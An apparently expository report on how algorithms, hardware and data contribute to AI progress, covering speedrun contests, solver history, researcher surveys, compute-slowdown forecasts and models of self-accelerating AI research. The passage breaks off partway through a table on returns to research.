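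If the reply is right, the smaller gains at fixed compute may overstate how fast algorithms would have improved without more hardware, because researchers might not have discovered some methods. Forethought used figures from the earlier version of the paper to calculate that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute actually grew, but only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Most of the gain at constant compute came from the transformer, so that doubling time would be much longer without it.

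On this view, future progress is harder to predict because larger runs could make new methods worthwhile that no one can detect today. This possibility affects whether AI could speed up its own development without more compute. Researchers could test it directly by giving comparable teams the same goal but different compute limits, then checking which methods each team finds and how well those methods work in a large run.

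### Training contests on fixed hardware

Public training contests measure progress in smaller steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, every entry must reach a loss of 3.28 on the same web text, using eight Nvidia H100s, so only the program differs between entries. The first entry took 45 minutes. According to *Aster* (2026), the record had fallen to 95.2 seconds by February 2026, a 28-fold speedup.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists what changed with each record. The next table groups the steps from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes by kind and multiplies the speed-ups within each group.

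| Kind of change | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Model architecture, such as connections that skip layers | 2.15× |
| Learning rate and position encoding | 1.43× |
| Muon, a new update rule, and refinements to it | 1.41× |
| Distributing Muon's extra work across the chips | 1.16× |
| Newer version of the PyTorch software | 1.09× |
| Shorter number format | 1.05× |
| All changes | 5.8× |

Changes to the model and how it learns account for about 84% of this improvement on a log scale. The last three kinds, which make the chips do similar work faster, account for 16%. This split is approximate because one of the architecture records also padded a table of word representations, which mainly makes the table's size suit the chip.

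Some later gains have come from further work on how the program uses the chip. Aster, an AI research system, set its record by making small improvements to kernels, which cut the time by 1.6%. Two other AI systems had earlier improved the record by 1.3% and 0.9%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that gains of this kind are limited, because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip.

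Since the contest measures time on one kind of chip, the records could reflect tuning to the H100 more than better algorithms. *TrainBridge* (2026), which describes an AI agent that adapts training programs to other hardware, partly tests this by running 27 of the records on an NPU, a different type of AI accelerator. Record 50 took 128 seconds on the original GPUs and 563 on the NPU, which the agent cut to 257 by retuning the program. So a good deal of the speed depends on fitting the program to the chip.

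The improvements between records carried over to the NPU much better. Going from record 39 to record 50 cut the time by 13% on the GPUs and by 11% on the NPU before any retuning. These records cover only a short, late stretch of the contest, but the result suggests the later entries were not just optimizations for one chip.

Even with fixed hardware, a list of records is not a controlled experiment, because each entry builds on the previous ones and the speed-up credited to a change depends on when it was added. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar contest for models that learn from databases. It acknowledges this limitation in its own records and adds a matched comparison with several random starting points.

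The contest's timing can also be misleading. The record run was 8.1 times faster than the original program, but checking the result took 60% of its time. The run also passed its target at the first scheduled check, so it may have reached the target earlier.

The larger limitation is that the contests use a small model and an easy target, so they don't reward methods that pay off only in large runs, and such methods seem to account for most historical progress. Some discoveries do work at scale, such as Muon, which developers used to train Kimi K2, a large language model. The fixed text also excludes improvements in data, which *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found to be more important than improvements in model design in small runs.

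That experiment also had a fixed-test problem. One of its collections, the Pile, was assembled to make training text more varied, with sources such as legal opinions and scientific papers, yet models trained on it did much worse than those trained on an older collection of web pages. This is probably because the test consisted mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which do little to measure the benefits of that variety.

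When the hardware also changes, a fall in cost combines the effects of hardware and algorithms. Nanochat, a recent program, matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting programs to chips and 8-fold from better data. On a log scale, hardware would then account for 28% and data for 33%. The split is a rough guess, since only the total comes from actual costs. Training nanochat on GPT-2's data and on 2019 chips could test it.

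### Old software on new machines

Researchers in older fields can run this kind of crossed test directly because old programs still work. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared two groups of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. For example, "A or B, and not A" is satisfied when A is false and B is true. Chip designers use such solvers in formal verification, where formulas can have millions of variables.

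The hardware team consisted of three solvers from 1996 to 2003, running on a 2019 computer with an Intel Xeon processor and 128 gigabytes of memory. The software team consisted of three solvers from 2016 to 2019, running on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III and 1.5 gigabytes. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem. Fichte and colleagues concluded that two decades of better algorithms had helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware.

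The design shows whether hardware or algorithms helped more, but not by how much. Measuring that also requires running the old solvers on the old machine as a baseline, and the new solvers on the new machine to see whether the gains multiply. The researchers looked for problems of intermediate difficulty, because both teams would solve easy problems and neither would solve very hard ones. They also warn that a practical comparison of this kind can rarely be complete.

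*Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold, Pedersen and colleagues, 2022) estimated the speedups from hardware and algorithms separately. These solvers find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to deliver goods. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the two decades. Better algorithms gave a further speedup of about 9 times for linear programs, where quantities can take any value, and about 50 times for mixed-integer programs, where some quantities, such as the number of lorries, must be whole numbers. On a log scale, algorithms contributed 42% of the gain for linear programs and 57% for mixed-integer programs.

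Even these figures understate algorithmic progress, because they cannot include problems that new solvers finish in seconds and old ones never finish. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a record that goes back further. Compiled by Bob Bixby, it shows how two commercial solvers for mixed-integer programs sped up between 1990 and 2019, independently of faster hardware.

Chess allows a similar comparison, with playing strength held fixed. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that the modern chess program Stockfish could play as well on a 1994 desktop computer as IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer did when it beat the world champion in 1997. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed by a factor of roughly 100. But engines based on neural networks lost more strength on slow machines than conventional engines did. As with the transformer, part of their advantage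 appears only when enough compute is available.

### Why the split varies between problems

Whether algorithms or hardware look more important can depend on the size of the problem. In the maximum subarray problem, for example, a program looks for the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, that run is 4, 2. For a list of n numbers, the first algorithms needed a number of steps proportional to n³, and later ones needed a number proportional to n, a speedup that grows as n². The Computing Community Consortium (2024) reports a calculation by Jayson Lynch that compares this speedup with a 30,000-fold improvement in hardware over 30 years.

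| Length of list | Gain from algorithm | Gain from hardware | Algorithm's share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000× | 30,000× | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000× | 30,000× | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000× | 30,000× | 73% |

Hardware accounts for the larger share of the improvement on the short list and algorithms for the larger share on the long ones, even though the two algorithms and the computers are the same. The two scaling curves show the same effect, but here anyone can derive the slopes exactly.

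*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveyed algorithmic progress using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30–43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

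Some algorithm families stop improving because an early algorithm was already close to the best possible. Others have improved more in theory than in practice, or the reverse. For example, the ellipsoid method for linear programs is guaranteed to finish in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but nobody has made it work well on real problems. Solvers instead use versions of the simplex method, which lack that guarantee but are far faster in practice. A survey that counts theoretical steps can therefore show a different amount of progress from a test like Koch's, which times actual solvers.

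### How far these results apply to AI

The older studies define hardware progress more narrowly than most discussions of AI do. A solver ran on one computer, so its hardware gain came from better machines, whereas AI developers have also bought far more chips. A fair comparison should therefore exclude the extra spending. If operations per dollar grow by 30–49% a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, algorithms account for 73–81% of the combined gain, compared with 42–57% for mathematical solvers. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows 1.5-fold a year, the upper limit from small training runs, the share is at most 50–61%, which is close to the older fields.

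This makes AI look less exceptional, but it doesn't show that the small-scale rate is correct. Even the higher rate could be consistent with progress in the older fields, where algorithms also gained more on larger problems.

AI research also differs in its goals. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the survey of algorithm families, covers only exact problems, in which an algorithm is guaranteed to find the right answer. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no faster algorithm exists for such a problem. Language modeling has no exact answer, and developers keep changing the tasks, the data and the size of the model. No comparable proof shows how much training methods could still improve.

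The finding that progress is uneven probably generalizes better than any estimate of the share due to algorithms or hardware. A few algorithm families account for the most dramatic gains, and in Gundlach's reconstruction, the move to the transformer alone accounts for most of the progress in language models since 2012. The average rate of past progress is therefore a poor guide to the next few years, which depend mostly on whether another change of that size arrives.

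## Surveys and forecasts on compute and algorithms

Several groups have asked AI researchers and forecasters how much AI progress depends on compute and how much on algorithms. In one series of surveys, researchers rated cheaper hardware and better algorithms as about equally important. In another survey, most researchers said skilled people mattered more to their own work than chips did.

Such answers are weak evidence about what caused past progress, but better evidence of what researchers think a bit more of each input would be worth. The two can differ considerably. If a laboratory increased its compute a hundredfold while keeping the same ten researchers, chips would explain most of the growth in its effective compute, but an eleventh researcher might now help more than another batch of chips.

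### A decade with less of each input

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked how much less progress in AI capabilities they would expect to have seen if the past decade had brought less of one input. Each respondent received three of the five versions of the question at random, so each version drew only 59 to 71 answers. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%, repeated the questions.

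| Imagined change | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 50% | 50% |

The hardware question is about cheaper computing, not larger purchases. If costs fall 20-fold in ten years, a dollar buys about 35% more computing each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips.

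Hardware has the highest figure in 2022, but it does not clearly stand out once we account for the size of the imagined cuts. Respondents imagined half as much funding, but for hardware they imagined costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold, which means that a dollar buys a quarter as much computing at the end of the decade. If halving the funding leaves 65% of progress, as the 2022 median implies, halving it again would leave about 42%. That is a loss of 58%, close to the 60% for hardware. The same calculation for 2016 gives a loss of 64%, which is more than the 50% that respondents gave for hardware.

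The medians also cannot be shares of past progress. The cut in the hardware question is 46% of the fall in costs on a log scale, so even if cheaper hardware had been the only source of progress, the loss would have been 46%, not the median of 60%. Likewise, halving algorithmic progress would cause the median loss of 50% only if algorithms were responsible for all progress. The losses are much smaller in the accounting of effective compute. If algorithms supply 42–60% of its growth and better chips 7–15%, the algorithm cut would directly remove 21–30% of that growth and the hardware cut 3–7%.

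Respondents may have had good reasons for their higher numbers. Cheaper chips also encourage laboratories to spend more and let researchers try more ideas, and the survey question includes such indirect effects while the accounting does not. But some respondents may have just assumed that halving the input would halve the output. The example answers in the 2016 questionnaire could also have increased the differences between the answers to different questions. The hardware question offered 75% and 20% as examples, the question on researchers 50% and 20%, and the other three only 20%.

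People often misjudge what would have happened otherwise, even in their own work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, warns about this in its own survey, citing an earlier study in which people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Estimating what would have happened across a whole field over a decade is even harder.

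For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as before. The newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, came out in September 2026. As its title suggests, its headline results concern timing and risks, not the value of inputs such as compute and algorithms.

The survey is also older than its publication date suggests. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts did the fieldwork in December 2024, sending 19,874 invitations, receiving 2,052 responses and analysing 1,580 of them. In the median forecast, machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. If the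 wording of a question can move a forecast by 56 years, a difference of ten percentage points between two inputs means little.

### Talent or chips

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed researchers about what holds them back in their own projects. *The Main Resource is the Human* reports the findings, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. The survey drew on about 31,000 contacts in the United States, mostly people who had published papers at leading venues, and received 533 full or partial responses in the spring and summer of 2022. Two thirds of those who finished it worked in universities.

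CSET asked respondents how important different factors had been to the project they considered their most significant contribution. About 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Because respondents could rate every factor highly, CSET also asked what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled. 52% said they would hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth said they would buy compute.

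Still, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute over the previous two years, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. These figures probably understate how much compute limits research, because people choose projects that fit the compute they have. One respondent wanted more compute but deliberately chose work that did not need it.

The same researchers gave compute more credit for the field's past progress than for their own success. For the previous decade, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress, and 31% that better algorithms had. For the next decade, the figures were 40% for compute and 53% for algorithms. The survey's main finding about talent is therefore consistent with the evidence that compute drove much of past progress.

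Researchers who used more compute worried more about getting enough of it and were more likely to see it as a driver of progress in both decades. They may know better than others what compute can do, or they may have chosen fields that depend on it. Surveying the same researchers before and after a change in their compute budget would help separate these explanations.

The survey predates ChatGPT, and the field has changed a great deal since. In a talk on the results, CSET said that growth in the largest models' computing needs was slowing. Judging by the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute since 2023, that slowdown did not last, if it happened at all. The survey's finding may still hold for a typical university researcher, but Gelles and colleagues noted that large general-purpose models were an exception, and those models now account for much of the field's spending.

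AI Impacts draws its survey sample from conferences where frontier companies now publish less, so the sample probably under-represents their staff, according to Portfolio. Those staff may hold different views from other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories.

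### The odds of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed 8 people with experience in AI research or forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who had excellent records on other questions. Both groups estimated the chance of a sharp acceleration, in which effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

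Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate greatly and that post-training was the most likely source of a large acceleration. Without faster compute growth, a threefold acceleration in effective compute would require algorithmic progress to accelerate by more than threefold. For example, if compute grew 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold in the baseline period, effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year, or about six-million-fold over six years. Matching that in two years would take about 2,460-fold growth a year. If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve roughly 550-fold a year, nearly six times its old pace on a log scale.

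Some of the acceleration may already have happened. In the best fit to the benchmark data of Ho, Denain and colleagues, capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, though the evidence for that change is weak. There is also little time left, because the last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027.

METR also asked how the odds would change if AI systems outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. But there were only eight experts, and their median depends on the two middle answers, so it can stay nearly the same even if the other answers change a lot. Some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The pilot is most useful for identifying an observation that would bring the two groups' forecasts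 closer together.

The forecast would also be difficult to resolve. METR's definition of effective compute allows a team about three months to adapt the older methods to the larger amount of compute. Nobody can run that experiment at the frontier, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models perform equally well.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, considered the possibility that AI progress will slow because compute growth slows. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing it. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

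Their model assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. It also assumes that new algorithms come from experiments that use compute E:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experimental compute grows steadily, A speeds up or slows down until the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. From then on, with growth measured in logarithms:

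growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth also halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency, so the horizon grows half as fast.

The next table shows a hypothetical slowdown, using two values from the paper. A tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold (an elasticity of 0.454), and λ / β is 0.95. The last row leaves out the link between compute and algorithms.

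| Case | Compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 3.7× | 6.8 months |
| Slower compute also slows algorithms | 2× | 1.9× | 13.6 months |
| Slower compute leaves algorithms unaffected | 2× | 3.7× | 9.1 months |

About half of the slowdown in the horizon's growth thus comes from the assumption that algorithms depend on compute. Cunningham and colleagues agree that past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, but Whitfill and colleagues call their own assumption contestable. The assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems do so much research that algorithms improve rapidly without more compute.

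Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028, which delays the arrival of an agent with a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

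Better chips could shorten these delays, since compute from better chips has the same effect in the model as compute from higher spending. But offsetting the hypothetical slowdown from fourfold to twofold annual growth in compute would require a very large improvement. If operations per dollar were growing 1.4-fold a year, they would have to grow 2.8-fold a year instead.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. Larger models had longer horizons, roughly as the formula predicts, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. Accounting for this levelling off makes the forecast more pessimistic, delaying a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Adding researchers as an input makes the forecast slightly less pessimistic, with a halving of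 compute growth reducing the horizon's growth by about 45%. None of these checks tests the most important assumption, that less experimental compute leads to slower algorithmic progress.

Laboratories might also respond to a shortage of compute by investing more in algorithms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth somewhat, but that this investment would partly offset the slowdown.

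More recent data also cast doubt on strict proportionality. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, puts the horizon's recent growth at about tenfold a year, nearly twice the earlier pace on a log scale. If the horizon followed compute, growth in compute for research and training should have sped up just as much. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, about fourfold growth a year in 2024 and 2025, shows no such jump, though it includes compute for serving customers and stops before 2026. The post suggests that models' heavier use of compute while answering may have temporarily boosted the horizon. If so, the old relationship could return once the boost fades. If algorithms have instead become less dependent on compute, a slowdown in compute growth would cause a shorter delay than the forecast implies.

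## Models of the feedback between AI, software and chips

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues makes little allowance for AI systems taking over AI research. Other economists and AI researchers have modelled that possibility to learn when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour. The most careful attempt to put numbers into such a model, from September 2026, suggests that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun. But the result depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, and some published values would reverse it.

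### The three loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could contribute to its own improvement. In the software loop, AI systems develop better algorithms, training data and ways of using models, and these produce more capable AI systems. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto wafers. In the chip-production loop, robots and AI systems mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories.

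AlphaChip and the circuits that OpenAI's models optimised are only a small part of the chip-technology loop, since it also includes research on manufacturing. AI-written kernels belong to the software loop because they get more performance out of existing chips.

| Loop | What it improves | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and use of models | About 50% | About 10^12-fold |
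| Chip technology | Quality of chips | About 65% | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Number of chips | About 80% | About 10^5-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The chances are rough judgements that ignore regulation and conflict. The estimate is 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill are most confident about chip production because twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones. But they expect AI to automate this loop last, and it has the longest delays.

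Of the possible millionfold gain in chip technology, only about a hundredfold is available within the current way of making chips. Energy efficiency has recently improved by about 40% a year, and at that pace a hundredfold gain would take about 14 years.

### Multiplying elasticities

Each link in a loop has an elasticity, and Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. For example, suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 2%, and that a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of new algorithmic improvements by 0.3%. The strength of this loop is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If either elasticity were zero, the strength of the loop would also be zero.

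Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, because researchers can build on them but have already made the easiest improvements. If this direct effect has an elasticity of 0.2, the total elasticity is 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency then makes improvements arrive 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast. But the next doubling requires twice as large an improvement, so it takes 2 ÷ 1.74 = 1.15 times as long as the last one, and progress slows. If capability had a stronger effect on research, with an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1.2 and each doubling would take 13% less time than the one before.

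Progress in this model therefore accelerates if the total exceeds 1. Each elasticity can change over time, so the acceleration may not last.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

The same condition becomes simpler if AI systems do all the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a common model of this case, in which AI labour equals compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so when efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

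What happens next depends on the return to research, r, which is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. In the next table, the first doubling takes 12 months, and a workforce that is twice as large does twice as much research.

| r | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Growth in AI workforce | Length of successive doublings (months) |
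|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 2× | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.78× | 2× | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.44× | 2× | 12, 8.6, 6.2, 4.5 |

At r = 1, the larger workforce exactly offsets the harder research. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if these values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

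That date is sensitive to the inputs. Under the table's assumptions, but with every improvement taking effect immediately, a tenfold speed-up takes about five years if r is 1.2 and algorithmic efficiency initially triples each year, but about ten months if r is 1.9 and efficiency initially grows tenfold a year.

The estimates of r are also less certain than the range suggests. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI, and a later estimate of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so values below the threshold are possible. All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research and compute was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and the modelling assumptions stylised.

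Treating efficiency as a larger workforce also assumes that a method that halves the compute needed to train a model halves the compute needed to run it. This may not hold, and only the saving in running models lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also describe a version with separate efficiencies for training and running models. Efficiency in running models adds another feedback loop, and the two loops together could pass the threshold even if neither did alone.

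### Software and chip research together

Chips make acceleration more likely because they also enlarge the AI workforce. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In their model, higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, or faster than exponential, if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

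The links between sectors form a matrix. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, each entry gives the percentage by which additions to one input rise when another input rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is greater than 1.

A simplified version with two sectors and constant spending is easier to follow. Suppose that over a short period software efficiency grows by s% and operations per dollar by h%. The AI workforce then grows by about (s + h)%. If AI does a share f of a sector's research and the number of human researchers stays the same, research effort in that sector grows by f × (s + h)%. Multiplying by r gives the growth of the sector's technology. Growth at a constant pace therefore requires:

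s = r(software) × f(software) × (s + h)

h = r(chips) × f(chips) × (s + h)

Adding the two lines and dividing by (s + h) gives:

r(software) × f(software) + r(chips) × f(chips) = 1

Growth accelerates if the left side is greater than 1 and fades if it is smaller. The next table covers several values, with r = 5 for chips. This matches both the figure calculated earlier from Bloom and colleagues' data and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's figure for operations per dollar.

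| Case | Software term | Chip term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software r = 1.2, fully automated; no AI in chip research | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Same, with 5% of chip research automated | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| Software r = 0.8, fully automated; no AI in chip research | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Same, with 5% of chip research automated | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Same, but r = 2 for chips | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
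| Software r = 0.8, 90% automated; 5% of chip research automated, r = 5 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

A small amount of automation in chip research has a large effect on the feedback because chips have had a high return to research. But it changes the outcome only if software alone falls slightly short of the threshold. The return to chip research may also be lower in future, because the historical figure includes physical inputs, such as laboratories and equipment, that AI labour can't supply.

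### The six-year singularity

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, the simulation reached a singularity, a date at which the curve goes to infinity, within six years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that perhaps nobody in the field expects this to literally happen. Some other limit must take over before that date.

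Six years is not a surprising result if one accepts full automation. In the simple software-only model, with efficiency tripling in the first year's pace and improvements taking effect at once, the time to a singularity is:

years = 1 ÷ ((1 − 1/r) × ln 3)

The formula gives a singularity after 10 years for r = 1.1, 5.5 years for r = 1.2 and 1.9 years for r = 1.9. At r = 1 or below, no singularity occurs, so a small error in r can move the date by years or remove it. These times do not come from the paper's simulation, which also includes the economic loop.

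The most important assumption is that software research is already fully automated when the simulation begins, because reaching that point may be the hardest part. Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long AI research projects in mid-2028. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. A system could therefore do most research tasks while people remained essential for the rest.

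Those remaining tasks matter less if AI labour can compensate for them, as it can in the two-sector formula. If AI does 5% of chip research, a thousandfold larger AI workforce raises total research effort by a factor of 1000^0.05, or 1.41. But if the other 95% of the work has to wait for people, even completing the automated 5% instantly saves only 5% of the time. Chip research then becomes 1.05 times as fast, and enlarging the AI workforce further doesn't speed it up, so the chip term in the formula falls to zero.

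Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That is reasonable, since reducing the human part of the work from 95% to 10% would raise the maximum speed-up from 1.05 times to 10 times. But the result then depends on how quickly the automated share rises, which is a much stronger assumption than the modest one of 5% automation. The published results from Google, Nvidia and OpenAI describe better circuits and shorter schedules but do not report the share of chip research that AI does. Measuring that share over several generations of chips would be the best test of this part of the model.

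The formula also assumes that a better chip design benefits the whole AI workforce at once, although companies first have to manufacture and install the chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a more general objection to continuous models. AI systems improve in steps, because somebody has to design and train each new version before it can contribute to the next. If each step took the same time, only a finite number of steps could happen before any given date, so capability could not become infinite by then, however large each step was.

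An old example by Ray Solomonoff shows that a singularity requires doubling times to keep shrinking with no lower limit. Suppose AI systems do all the research that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 45 months and every later one takes three. Speed then grows 16-fold a year indefinitely.

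This objection rules out a literal singularity in any realistic case, but not extremely fast progress. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last. The objection also makes the "six years" figure less informative, because the date at which a curve goes to infinity is a poor guide to how capable AI systems would be a year earlier.

The strength of the economic loop is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which helps pay for chips. But investors still supply much of the money these companies spend, so spending depends on investors' expectations as well as revenue.

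### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. They rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

To estimate the return to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Dividing the logarithm of the growth in efficiency by the logarithm of the growth in effort gives a return of 1. Research effort combines human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew roughly two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold, so tripling is a plausible average.

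Cunningham and colleagues take the effect of efficiency on capability from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

The remaining factor is the percentage by which research effort rises for each ECI point. The condition holds if this factor exceeds 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

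There is almost no direct evidence for this factor. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The comparison is loose because the survey was for Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gain is for Opus 4.8.

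The 16 points correspond to about a 12-fold increase in effective compute. With a return of 1, research effort would have had to grow just as much, but even the optimistic survey answer gives only a fourfold gain.

### How other returns change the verdict

The next table repeats the arithmetic with other values for the return to research. The lowest and highest values are each the logarithm of a different estimate of algorithmic progress, divided by the logarithm of 3 for a tripling in research effort. The lowest uses the finding by Gundlach's team of at most 1.5-fold progress a year in small training runs, and the highest uses Ho's estimate of 10-fold for all stages of training.

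| Return to research | Source of the value | Research effort needed over 16 points | Loop strength if effort rose fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Efficiency grows 1.5× a year | 790× | 0.21 |
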